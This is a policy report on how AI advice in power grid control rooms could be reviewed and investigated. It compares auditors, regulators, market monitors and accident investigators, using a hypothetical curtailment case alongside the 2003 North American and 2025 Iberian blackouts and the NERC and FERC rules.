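An audit firm's contract sets out what it must check. The firm typically visits once a year, takes a sample of records and writes an opinion for whoever hired it. It can't order changes, but it can refuse to give a clean opinion, which matters if a regulator, insurer or customer insists on one.

Accreditation means a separate body checks the firm's staff, methods and conflict-of-interest rules, and can withdraw its approval. This is a reasonable way to keep out auditors who don't understand machine learning or power grids. It does much less to stop clients from influencing auditors, since the auditors who reported false readings in Gujarat also had certificates.

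The accrediting body also has to be independent, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board is a good model. It approves utilities' training programmes, not auditors, but its design would transfer easily. According to Gallier, the board has 16 to 24 members from the industry, universities and other fields, some of them nominated by the nuclear regulator. Five members decide each case, and three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The board makes a new decision on each programme every six years, and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation at other times. A similar board for AI auditors could have a majority from outside the power industry.

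Client pressure needs a different remedy, which is to have someone other than the audited company hire the auditor. For example, DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statements* (2025) explains that the inspector general contracted the accounting firm KPMG to audit FERC's accounts and reviewed its work. KPMG was responsible for the opinion, and FERC didn't run the contract. A grid regulator could hire auditors for decision logs in the same way and recover the cost from the companies. But this precedent covers only financial accounts, for which auditors have long-established rules on what counts as an error. Nobody has written equivalent rules for deciding whether a 200 MW cut was necessary.

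The result at Northmoor would therefore depend heavily on the contract. If the auditor had to check only whether an authorised operator had approved each cut, for the right amount and before the command went out, the entry would pass on every point, and the company would get a clean report on a decision with three faults. If the auditor also had to check whether the software showed operators the best options it had calculated, they would find the hidden switch. They might then question the 11 seconds as well, but would find the wrong share only by using a separate simulator. So the client shouldn't write the criteria alone, even if somebody else picks the firm.

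### A regulator's inspectors

A government inspector doesn't need the company's consent. Her salary comes from public money or a levy on the industry, and the regulator decides where she goes. Depending on the law, she can demand original records, order corrections and seek penalties. She reports her findings to the regulator, which often publishes at least a summary.

FERC completed ten audits in the 2024 fiscal year, which produced 55 findings of noncompliance, 240 recommendations and $46 million in refunds and other recoveries. Companies acted on most of the recommendations within six months. FERC completed ten more audits in 2025, with 63 findings and about $80 million in recoveries, according to GRC Report's *U.S. Energy Regulator Sharpens Focus on Market Integrity & Oversight*. Companies respond to an auditor who can make them pay money back. These figures don't show how many problems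 the auditors missed.

Ten audits a year is also very few. At that pace, a regulator with 100 grid companies to cover would audit each one every ten years on average. More inspectors would help, but few people are qualified to do the work.

A cheaper way to cope with thin staffing is to use data to choose where to send inspectors. According to GRC Report, FERC's staff carried out more than 3,700 market surveillance reviews in fiscal 2025, which led to only 11 referrals. A regulator could similarly ask every company for monthly counts of AI recommendations, overrides and missing log entries, and send inspectors where the numbers look unusual.

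Inspectors also need the originals, since a company may give them false information. In October 2025, FERC approved a settlement in which the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power agreed to pay $350,000 for giving false information in a reliability audit. Mondaq describes penalties for inaccurate information as rare, which could mean that few companies mislead their auditors or that few are caught.

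An inspector would probably never look at the Northmoor cut, because it caused no blackout or complaint. If she did, she could find all three faults by demanding the screen designs, the supplier's test results and the flow measurements for Line 7. She might still be unable to require a better display, because regulators can usually enforce only existing rules, and hiding a useful option may not break any of them.

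### A standing monitor with continuous data access

The closest model for a permanent reviewer is the market monitor in US wholesale electricity markets. Monitors look for price manipulation and flaws in the market's rules. Western Resource Advocates (2024), an environmental group, lists outside firms as the monitors for PJM, ERCOT and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest. California's system operator and SPP use internal units.

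For the operators that FERC oversees, the Code of Federal Regulations gives the monitor complete access to the operator's databases of market information. The monitor has exclusive control of any data it creates from them, and the operator may not alter its reports or dictate its conclusions. The monitor reports to the operator's board, excluding any managers who sit on it, although an internal monitor may report to management if an outside one does the core work. The monitor's staff may not have a significant financial stake in companies that trade in the market, and anyone seeking a job with such a company must tell a supervisor and withdraw from matters that affect it.

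The monitor reports at least quarterly to the operator, FERC, state commissions and market participants, with a fuller report each year. It can't give orders. If it has good reason to suspect a violation, it must refer the case privately to FERC and then stop investigating unless FERC asks it to continue. It also must not help administer the market's rules, so that it doesn't have to judge its own work.

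PJM's monitoring contract is one example. After the 2007 dispute, a settlement moved the monitoring from PJM's internal unit to Monitoring Analytics, a new company formed by the unit's former head, Joseph Bowring (FERC, 2008). The current contract, which PJM (2024) filed for approval, runs from 2026 to the end of 2031. PJM pays the firm, and PJM's board reviews its performance at least once a year but may not direct its work. The firm hires and fires its own staff.

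The monitor has good access to records and tools, but its pay and future employment are less secure. PJM's board has a say in whether the firm gets another contract, and the latest renewal involved a mediator from FERC. PJM has also lent the firm money for equipment and working capital. For security reasons, PJM can run background checks on the monitor's staff and disqualify people who fail. Such checks are sensible for anyone handling grid data, but they also give PJM some control over who reviews it.

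FERC seems to take the monitors seriously. In 2025, 16 of the monitors' 22 referrals led to further inquiries, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. This suggests the referrals were good, though it doesn't show how many violations the monitors missed.

Even "complete" access has limits. PJM kept its monitor out of meetings between its board and its members, and the monitor complained to FERC (RTO Insider's *Monitor Seeks Access to PJM Liaison Committee Meetings*). FERC sided with PJM, and the monitor asked a federal appeals court to review the decision (Law360's *PJM Watchdog Challenges FERC's Meeting Roadblock*). The monitor also believed that PJM should connect large data centres only if PJM could serve them reliably. Because it couldn't order PJM to do this, it had to file a complaint with FERC in November 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Grid Watchdog Wants PJM to Have Authority to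 Reject Data Centers*, 2025).

A market monitor might well notice the wasted power at Northmoor. The cut lasted 54 minutes and wasted about 180 MWh, worth roughly $7,000 at an assumed $40 per MWh. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), "inappropriate dispatch" is a market violation if it raises substantial concerns about unnecessary inefficiency. One small cut wouldn't meet that test, but 100 a year would waste about $700,000, and a monitor that watches continuously is well placed to see the pattern. If its data included line flows, it could also find the wrong share. Rises and drops in wind would roughly cancel out over many cuts, so the average effect on Line 7 would be close to 30% of the reduction.

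It would miss the 11 seconds, because market data don't include what was on the operator's screen. A case in New England shows why the reasons behind an instruction matter. In June 2025, the system operator manually held down a hydroelectric unit's output for half an hour because of a constrained line, then charged the owner for producing too little. FERC later allowed a refund of about $68,000, according to Troutman Energy Report, although the charge looked fair from the output figures alone.

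A monitor for AI decisions would therefore need the decision log as well as the market data. Access to both would probably make it the most effective of the six options, but also the most attractive target for an attacker. It would be expensive for a single factory, which has no market monitor to build on.

### Worker or consumer representatives

The people who work with the AI, or who are affected by its mistakes, could also appoint reviewers. Workers in Britain already have a similar role in workplace safety. Under the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977, a recognised trade union can appoint safety representatives, and the employer gives them paid time for the work. They can inspect the workplace every three months, look into complaints and see safety documents that the law requires the employer to keep, but they can't order the employer to change anything. It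 is hard to measure how many accidents they prevent, because workplaces with strong unions differ from others in many ways.

Consumers have a weaker role in US electricity markets. FERC requires system operators to let customers and other affected groups present their views to the board, with minority positions heard at the same time as the majority's. These groups may still disagree. Utility Dive reported that PJM's monitor filed its complaint about data centres only days after members and other interested groups had failed to settle on a new policy. A panel of representatives would probably be better at asking awkward questions than at deciding whether an operator was right.

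Confidentiality is the hardest problem, because a decision log shows which lines are close to their limits. Under FERC's rules on market data, grid operators normally publish companies' bids within three months but hide the companies' identities. A panel could similarly see old log entries with the names of lines and power stations removed, which would partly solve the problem. This would work less well on a small grid, where the panel would recognise the only wind farm producing 620 MW.

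The company could instead let two or three representatives read the full entries in a secure room, under a confidentiality agreement. But the agreement would stop them from telling the people they represent what they had seen, and reporting back is much of the reason for having representatives. It seems better to publish totals, such as the number of cuts and overrides, and let a few representatives read the entries behind any total that worries them.

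At Northmoor, a control room worker might be the only reviewer who could easily explain the 11 seconds. Perhaps two phones were ringing, or operators had to write a report whenever they rejected the AI's advice. But she might also be too quick to defend a colleague and blame the software. A consumer representative would ask who paid for the lost wind power and whether there was another way to protect the line, which could lead someone to the Eastgate switch. Neither reviewer would be likely to find the wrong share, and neither could make the company correct it.

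### The options compared

| Option | Who appoints and pays | What it sees, and how often | What it can order | Who reads its findings | What happens with Northmoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The company's board | The whole log, every week | Nothing, but the board can | The board | Finds the hidden option and the 11 seconds; probably misses the wrong share |
| Peer evaluation | Member companies, through dues | Performance data all year; a visit about every two years | Nothing, but can press the chief executive or suspend membership | The company, the peer body and perhaps an insurer | Never reads the entry, but may notice the poor display and hasty approvals |
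| Hired auditor | Usually the company; better, a regulator or common fund | A sample, usually once a year | Nothing, but can refuse a clean opinion | Whoever hired the auditor | Passes the entry unless the criteria cover hidden options |
| Regulator's inspectors | Government, from taxes or a levy | Whatever the law allows, perhaps every few years | Corrections and penalties for broken rules | The regulator, and often the public | Could find all three faults, but probably never comes |
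| Standing monitor | The system operator pays; its board reviews performance | Market data, continuously | Nothing, but can refer cases to the regulator | The board, the regulator and the public | Notices the wasted power and perhaps the wrong share; misses the 11 seconds |
| Worker or consumer representatives | A union or consumer body appoints; the company or a levy pays | Documents or masked entries, perhaps every three months | Nothing | The people they represent | May explain the 11 seconds and question the waste; misses the wrong share |

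The reviewers who would see the most have the least power to order changes. Only inspectors can compel a company to act, and they are the least likely to visit. This is a strong argument for combining the options instead of choosing the best one.

### Combining them

Several industries already use more than one reviewer. In nuclear training, INPO's staff evaluate a programme, the accrediting board decides whether to approve it, and the NRC checks each year that the process still meets federal rules. FERC allows a system operator to have both an internal and an outside market monitor. If the internal monitor intervenes in the market, the outside one must check how well it does so. Western Resource Advocates recommends this model for at least the first three years of a new market. *Market Oversight and Data Access*, a draft plan for a western US market, also combines reviewers, keeping an internal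 monitor, a surveillance committee and a separate market expert.

For AI decisions, one workable arrangement has insiders read often, an outsider reread a sample, and a regulator with the right to see the originals. Suppose the company's team reads all 1,200 large cuts, overrides and near misses in a year, plus 3,000 entries chosen at random. The outsider rereads a random tenth of these and replays some of them on her own simulator. The regulator compares 60 entries with the original records. At ten minutes an entry, and with invented hourly rates, the yearly cost looks like this:

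| Reviewer | Reading | Other work | Total hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's team | 700 hours | None | 700 | $100 | $70,000 |
| Outsider | 70 hours | 30 hours for replays and a report | 100 | $250 | $25,000 |
| Regulator | 10 hours | 30 hours for travel and a report | 40 | $100 | $4,000 |

The total is $99,000 and 840 hours, or about half of one person's working year. It leaves out software, storage and the operators' time, which could easily cost more than the reading.

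The team should find the hidden option and the 11 seconds within weeks. The outsider has only a one in ten chance of rereading this entry. But if the AI recommended 30 large cuts at Northmoor that year, she has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of rereading at least one of those entries, and her simulator could then expose the wrong share. If the company refuses to correct it, she can report the problem to the regulator.

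The outsider also checks the team. At the error rates used earlier, the team's 4,200 entries should include about 27 wrong decisions. If the team wrongly passes 20 of these, the outsider has an 88% chance of rereading at least one. If it passes only five, her chance falls to 41%. She is therefore fairly likely to catch a careless or dishonest team, but much less likely to catch one that is occasionally lenient.

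All of this assumes that the log is complete, that the company doesn't choose or pay the outsider directly, and that the regulator sometimes uses its rights. The last assumption is probably the weakest, because regulators manage so few audits. The outsider also has to use her own simulator, and each reviewer needs a written assignment. Gaube and colleagues point out that companies have to assign oversight to particular people. Without written assignments, the team may read less carefully because it expects the outsider to check, and the outsider may do the same because she trusts the team.

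The cost is also a heavier burden for small utilities, because they need a random sample almost as large as a big utility's. A national system operator could easily afford $99,000 a year, but a town's electricity company with one AI product might decide that the product isn't worth it. Ten such companies could share a review team and an outsider, and if they all use the same product, they could read one sample from their combined logs. The sample would have to include every company, since a faulty meter or a badly chosen setting at one of them could otherwise go unnoticed.

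## Who examines the record after a blackout or plant accident

A routine reviewer has to guess which of 105,000 log entries to examine. An accident investigator starts with a blackout or an explosion and works backwards, so she knows roughly which hours matter. She can ask for every record from those hours, including records held by suppliers and neighbouring companies. Nobody would investigate the cut at Northmoor this way, because the investigation would cost far more than the lost wind power was worth.

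Starting from a disaster also has drawbacks. Knowing the outcome can make an operator's reasonable decision look careless to the investigator. She learns little about how often an AI gives bad advice, since she never sees the bad advice that did no harm.

Finding the causes of an accident is a different job from deciding who is liable for it. If the hot transformer explodes, an investigator can list a faulty thermometer, a model that relied on it and a manager who postponed maintenance as causes, and suggest a remedy for each. A court has to decide who broke a legal duty and who pays. Once money is at stake, the operator's lawyer may advise her to say nothing. Governments often give the two jobs to different bodies for this reason.

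### August 2003: alarms that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The next day, the American president and the Canadian prime minister set up a joint task force led by the US energy secretary and Canada's natural resources minister. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not know that its alarms had failed.

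| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, then the alarm software stalls | Apparently nothing |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring utility phones at 14:32; the operator has no alarm and dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and a backup takes over the stalled software | An IT engineer gets an automatic page |
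| 14:54 | The backup fails too | IT staff get another page but don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects | Nothing |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | IT staff believe they have fixed the problem |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and disconnects | The regional coordinator, MISO, phones at 15:36 about an overload |
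| 15:41 | The first line disconnects for good | An operator tells IT staff about the alarms at 15:42 |
| Just after 16:00 | The blackout begins to spread | |

FirstEnergy's operators believed the grid was fine because they were receiving no alarms, as they would with a healthy grid. Their alarm system had failed, and the control system had no way to alert them to that failure. Some paper charts on the wall kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. The rest of the system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring grid operators, which is why those operators kept phoning FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's operators could have checked the lines screen by screen, but they didn't know they had to.

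This was conventional software from 1995, but an AI adviser could fail in the same way. If the congestion adviser at Northmoor stalled, the operator would see no recommendations and might assume that no line needed one. A company can guard against this with a separate program that raises an alarm whenever the adviser misses a scheduled run.

### How investigators rebuilt the afternoon

The investigators worked from operators' logs, transcripts of phone calls, computer records, relay data and interviews. They needed all of these because individual records were often ambiguous. One operator's log had an entry marked 14:14 about the loss of alarms. If the operator wrote it at 14:14, somebody in the control room knew about the problem almost 90 minutes before IT staff heard of it. But the investigators couldn't tell whether the operator had added it later. Software that stamps each entry with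 the time of writing would have shown when the operator wrote it.

Investigators used phone transcripts to test FirstEnergy's account. The company said it had discovered the 15:05 line failure while looking into MISO's call at 15:36, but the investigators found nothing in the logs or transcripts to show that it knew of the failure before the blackout.

The investigators also checked the electronic records against physical evidence. Relay data for the 15:05 failure had the typical pattern of a short circuit through a tree and gave the location of the fault. A field team found a felled tree there with burn marks almost 36 feet up. Somebody had already taken parts of it away, so the team could only estimate its full height. The investigators looked through three years of outage records to make sure the damage didn't come from an earlier accident. The line had been carrying only 44% of its rated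 load, which ruled out an overload.

The explanation of the software failure was less independent. FirstEnergy's own analysis suggested that the program had stalled on one alarm while new data piled up behind it. Its staff realized only that night, on a call with the supplier, GE, that restoring the alarms would have required restarting the whole system. Investigators of an AI failure would probably depend even more on the company and supplier, since fewer outsiders could test a learned model.

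The Task Force's top recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. The rules had been voluntary until then, and NERC had none on trees near power lines. The Task Force also wanted NERC's funding to keep it independent of the companies it oversees, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress gave FERC the power to approve and enforce binding reliability standards.

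### April 2025: 27 seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. European law required an expert panel to investigate. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, lists the panel's 49 members, who came from system operators, regional coordination centres and energy regulators. The two chairs worked for the Austrian and Hungarian system operators, which the blackout hadn't affected. But the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator had members on the panel. The companies that own power stations had none, although their equipment was a large part of the investigation. This made the panel more independent of those companies than of the system operators.

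The panel found no single cause. Voltage rose too high, and generators that had been helping to hold it down disconnected, which raised it further. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) gives the sequence to the millisecond. The first large disconnection came at 12:32:57 and the final collapse 27 seconds later, at 12:33:24.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, does not list AI among the causes, but conventional automation played a large part. Protection devices automatically disconnected generators, and many had settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. In the first large disconnection, a device near Granada cut off 355 MW while the main grid was at about 418 kV, well below the Spanish limit of 435 kV. Automatic systems then cut off customers to save the grid, but this couldn't stop a collapse caused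 by high voltage.

Manual control was also part of the problem. Spain uses equipment called shunt reactors to lower the voltage, and operators have to switch them on manually. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators didn't have time to connect the rest. So the blackout is a poor argument for either keeping a human in every loop or trusting automatic settings that nobody has checked.

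### The data that came late or not at all

The panel had trouble getting the data it needed from some companies, although heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that it had more than 300 gigabytes, which over 75 experts helped to analyse. System operators in Portugal and France delivered their data on time, but local grid companies and generators in Spain were reluctant to share theirs and cited confidentiality. In the letter *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), ENTSO-E asked the Spanish energy minister for help and promised to use the data only for the investigation. By mid-July, ENTSO-E (2025) could confirm that every party had provided some data, though the panel still had to check whether it was complete.

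WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigating panel as saying that it couldn't establish why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because the fault recordings were missing. The owners all said they had no such recordings. Many clocks were also out of sync. Two disconnections near Badajoz came 0.36 seconds apart, so a clock half a second out could have reversed their recorded order, and with it the apparent cause and effect.

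The panel's recommendations on data follow from these gaps. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel wants operators to detect dangerous oscillations automatically with the grid's existing measuring devices, and to check after every unexpected disconnection whether the generator was allowed to disconnect. At least ten disconnections on the day of the outage broke the requirements. The panel also wants operators to save a snapshot of the shared European grid model promptly after an incident, which would make later simulations and any replay of an AI's advice more accurate.

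Spain has begun to change its rules. The regulator CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) describes a November 2025 decree that told the system operator to review several aspects of how it runs the grid, including the minimum monitoring needed to analyse an incident and how companies should submit data afterwards. Regulators should extend this kind of review to AI logs without waiting for an accident.

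### The US Chemical Safety Board

The United States has a permanent investigator for chemical accidents, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Congress created it in 1990 and modeled it on the board that investigates plane and train crashes. It has a budget of around $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026).

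The law protects the CSB's independence fairly well. Mondaq's *President’s FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC* quotes a clause that frees CSB staff from supervision by any other federal agency. The president can remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The board has five seats with fixed five-year terms, and the Senate must confirm each member (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*). But the White House and Congress control the budget, so they could weaken the board without removing any members.

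The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can demand documents and testimony, but it can only recommend changes, not order them or fine a company. This leaves it free to look beyond broken rules. A former official at OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, told WTOP News that the CSB can examine causes that regulations may not cover, such as fatigue, poor maintenance and changes in management. Another example would be a screen that hides the best option from an operator.

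The same law stops anyone from using the CSB's conclusions, findings or recommendations as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The underlying facts remain available, so an injured worker's lawyer can still demand the company's control-system data and hire an expert to interpret it.

The CSB's investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured 180, depended heavily on recorded plant data. Operators restarting a unit had pumped liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A badly calibrated sensor showed less than 10 feet of liquid, slowly falling, when the tower held more than 150 feet. A separate high-level alarm never sounded. The recorded flows contradicted the sensor's falling reading, because liquid was entering the tower and none was leaving. But the control system displayed the two flows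 on different screens, which made the contradiction easy to miss.

BP's first report on the explosion focused on operators and supervisors who hadn't followed procedures. The CSB agreed that they had made mistakes, but it also blamed staff fatigue, neglected equipment and years of cost-cutting, and criticised BP's management up to the board of directors. A company investigating itself would have found it much harder to publish such criticism.

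The CSB's future is uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly proposed closing it, arguing that it duplicates the work of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress funded it through September 2026, but by early that year it had only two members and no quorum, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

In May 2026, a tank failure at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people, and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) began investigating within a day. The following month, the House considered cutting the CSB's budget to about $8.2 million (Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* (2026)). A House committee then backed $14 million for the next year, which both chambers and the president still had to approve (KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board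 at risk of losing funding* (2026)).

The CSB was still active in late November 2026, when it renewed a warning about equipment that lets plants shut off leaks remotely, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). Its recommendations on this to the EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years, which illustrates how little an investigator can do when regulators don't act.

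### Who should hold the AI's records

After an accident, the company has good reasons to keep control of its computers, because it has to restore power or make the plant safe and it knows the systems best. But it also has the strongest motive to lose evidence. A regulator would be more neutral, but it might later prosecute the company or have to defend its own decision to approve the AI.

The investigator responsible for finding the cause should probably take a sealed copy of the record within hours, while the company keeps using the originals. Both sides can record the copy's digital fingerprint so that neither can change it unnoticed. The investigator should let the company and the supplier watch any test that could damage the evidence. If a country has no permanent investigator for the grid, its regulator could appoint someone in advance to receive the copy, since a panel like the Iberian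 one may not be formed until two weeks after the blackout.

Speed matters because some of the evidence disappears without anyone trying to destroy it:

| Evidence | Usual holder | How it gets lost | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log and screen recordings | Grid or plant company | Automatic deletion | Stop deletion and copy the files |
| Model and settings in use | Company or supplier | A routine update replaces them | Suspend updates and save the old version |
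| Data on the supplier's servers | Supplier | Deletion after a fixed period | Send a written order to preserve it |
| Relay and meter recordings | Several companies | New events overwrite old ones | Download them and note any clock errors |
| What the operator remembers | Operator | She forgets, or hears other people's versions | Interview her within days |

Restarting a computer also wipes its working memory, which may hold the only evidence of why a program stalled. A company could set its AI servers to save this memory automatically before a restart, but restoring power to a hospital should take priority over saving it.

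The AI supplier's records are the hardest to secure. ENTSO-E wrote to the Spanish minister for help 30 days after the blackout, and it took 78 days for all the parties to supply data. If the missing evidence had been on the servers of an AI supplier that deletes its logs after 30 days, it would have started to disappear the day ENTSO-E wrote.

A court order may come too late, or have no force if the supplier is abroad. The company therefore needs a contract that makes the supplier keep its logs for at least a year and freeze them within a day of a written notice. The contract should give an accident investigator direct access, because otherwise the supplier can reply that its customer's data are confidential. If the supplier won't hand over the model, it could deposit a copy of each version with a third party, or let the investigator run the old version on its premises. Small utilities can't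 usually win such terms by themselves, so a regulator would have to require them of anyone who sells AI for control rooms. (The EU AI Act's separate duty to report serious incidents tells the authorities that something happened, but a report is no substitute for the logs.)

### Does protecting testimony weaken accountability?

An operator who accepted the AI's advice without reading it is more likely to admit this if the admission can't get her fired or be used in a lawsuit. The log can show that she accepted the advice in 11 seconds, but perhaps only she can explain that the AI had raised 30 false alarms that morning. An investigator who never hears this may recommend more training when the real remedy is a better model, and the same accident could then happen in another control room that uses the same software.

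The case against protection is also strong. Families in Longview may reasonably ask why a court can't use the findings of the most thorough investigation into the deaths. Their lawyers have to pay experts to establish the causes again, which a large company can afford more easily than the families can. Protection could also lead investigators to avoid naming anyone, even an executive who ignored repeated warnings.

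People still argue publicly about blame after a report that assigns none. ENTSO-E's chairman called the Iberian report "an expert analysis, not an attribution of liability", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). In a press release about the same report, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that it "did not fail" and that the findings showed no breach on its part. The power companies Endesa and Iberdrola had meanwhile commissioned a rival analysis from three engineering professors, Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, and given them data that weren't public. Red Eléctrica and the power companies therefore each had a technical report to cite. The Spanish regulator's own investigation was still open in March 2026.

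The 2003 Task Force, by contrast, listed violations of NERC's standards alongside the causes. This caused little difficulty at the time because the standards were voluntary and breaking them carried no penalty. Publishing such a list now could expose companies to fines, and their lawyers would want to sit in on every interview.

A reasonable compromise is to protect what people tell the investigator, but not what machines recorded. A decision log doesn't depend on witnesses' candour, so a court can use it without discouraging them from speaking. But this rule gives companies a reason to record less. There is no evidence that the Spanish generating companies deliberately avoided keeping fault recordings, but the missing recordings did spare some of them a finding about why their equipment disconnected. The law would have to set the minimum contents of a log and penalise a missing one heavily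 enough that a company never benefits from losing it.

We don't know how much more people say when the law protects them, because nobody has tested this the way Duflo and colleagues tested auditors in Gujarat. Protection should not cover an operator who lies to the investigator or a manager who deletes the log. It also needn't keep an honest witness out of court, since a judge could still question her under oath without seeing what she had told the investigator.

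## How energy regulators have assigned responsibility and review

A law on the minimum contents of a log would have to fit with rules that energy regulators already enforce. In North America, the most important are the reliability standards that became mandatory after the 2003 blackout. They specify in detail who must staff a control room and what the company must do to keep the grid stable, but they don't require anyone to review an AI's advice.

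### How North America's grid rules work

Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC certifies one organisation to write reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. It chose NERC in 2006, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Robb (2026), testifying to Congress for NERC, described it as a not-for-profit body that works with grid companies, consumers and governments across North America.

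A team of mostly industry engineers drafts each standard. Companies and other interested groups vote on it, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC's approval can be fairly quick. NERC submitted several standards on the data and models that grid planners and operators need in November 2025, and FERC had approved them by late February, according to another notice in the Federal Register (2026).

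FERC can order NERC to produce a standard, but it can't rewrite one itself. FERC's *Summaries July 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) describes such an order on the risks of connecting large computing loads to the grid, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. FERC could order a standard on AI decision logs in the same way.

Six regional bodies do most of the auditing. They examine records, interview staff and propose penalties, which NERC and FERC can review. The legal maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, though most penalties are far smaller. NERC's rules of procedure require an audit at least every three years for the organisations that coordinate a region, balance supply and demand, or run high-voltage lines. For power station owners, such as Northmoor's, the regional body sets the audit schedule according to risk, with no fixed interval.

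These auditors are more independent than the ones in Gujarat were under the old system. A grid company can't choose or dismiss its regional body, which is funded by charges that FERC approves. The standards are the weaker point, because the companies that must follow them also help write them and vote on them. Even a completely independent auditor may have no rule to apply to a bad display.

### What the standards would show about Northmoor

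Suppose Line 7 is in the United States and an auditor asks about the cut on 12 November. The standard TOP-001 requires the company that runs the line to keep its part of the grid reliable, either by acting directly or by giving an "Operating Instruction", which NERC's glossary defines as a command by operating personnel. A wind farm that receives one must obey unless it physically can't or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

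On a plain reading, a closed-loop AI could signal the Northmoor wind farm to reduce its output, but it couldn't give an Operating Instruction. If Northmoor ignored the signal, the grid company might find it harder to show that Northmoor had broken the rule. This problem doesn't arise in advisory mode, because the operator gives the command.

Another standard, PER-003, requires these companies to staff their real-time desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing education. An AI can't hold one, so a company can't replace its operators with software. But the standard covers only who staffs the desk, so a company complies even if its certified operator accepts every recommendation without reading it, or watches a closed-loop system that she has no time to stop.

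NERC also has cybersecurity standards, known as CIP (critical infrastructure protection). According to a post on the industry forum Energy Central, they neither allow nor forbid generative AI because NERC drafted almost all of them before it became important. They still apply to AI that connects to covered equipment, and Mondaq (2026) highlights CIP-007, on system security, and CIP-010, on changes to system configuration.

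CIP-007 requires companies to log events such as logins, failed logins and malicious software. From these logs, an auditor could learn that operator 0417 logged in at 13:55, but nothing about Line 7. CIP-010 is more useful because it requires companies to authorise and record changes to software, and those records could prove that version 3.2.1 was running that afternoon. Mondaq warns that companies may struggle to meet such duties if their models change frequently, but not knowing which model was running would be a serious problem even without these duties.

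These standards may not cover the adviser. They apply to systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. Bad advice that an operator accepts in 11 seconds seems to qualify, but the company could reply that only the operator acts on the grid. An auditor also has to check which version of a standard applied on the day. In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards that let companies run several virtual computers on one machine, and approved retiring the old versions (Federal Register, 2026).

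A NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats the technology as support for operators and favours keeping a person in the loop. This is sensible, but an auditor can't find a company in violation for ignoring a white paper. None of the standards requires a record of the alternatives on the operator's screen, the model's confidence or how long the operator took to answer.

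### The company answers for the model's mistakes

TOP-001 also requires the company to ensure an assessment of the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a line or generator failed. If a company gives this job to a learned model that stalls from 14:00 to 15:30, the company has missed two assessments and broken the standard. The text has no exception for software, and the registered company is responsible whether a model or a human operator misses the assessments.

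Mondaq treats it as an open question whether a violation caused by an AI carries the same exposure to enforcement as one caused by a person. The cause may affect the size of the penalty, but it seems unlikely to affect whether a violation occurred. Under NERC's penalty guidelines, the penalty depends partly on whether managers were involved in an intentional violation or tried to conceal one. It also depends on the company's record, whether it reported itself, how well it cooperated and whether it had a compliance programme. A company that noticed the stalled model in its own log and reported it the same day could therefore expect a lighter penalty than one that had no log.

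FERC's enforcement staff say that relying on AI in energy trading is no defence to a charge of market manipulation. They say the company remains responsible even if the AI recommended or directed the trade, and individual traders may be responsible too. *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), by Baker Botts, a law firm that advises energy companies, describes this guidance, which appears in an addendum to FERC's enforcement report of 19 November 2026.

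This guidance doesn't cover reliability standards, and FERC presents the report as mainly about protecting consumers from fraud and manipulation. To prove manipulation, FERC has to show intent. Its staff reject the excuse that a trader's AI model has no intent, and plan to look for intent in how people trained and monitored the AI. The same reasoning should still apply at least as strongly to a missed assessment, because that breaks the standard whatever anyone intended.

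The reliability standards are also more lenient toward individual employees than the trading guidance is. NERC penalizes registered companies, so the operator who accepted the AI's advice isn't fined, though her employer can still discipline her.

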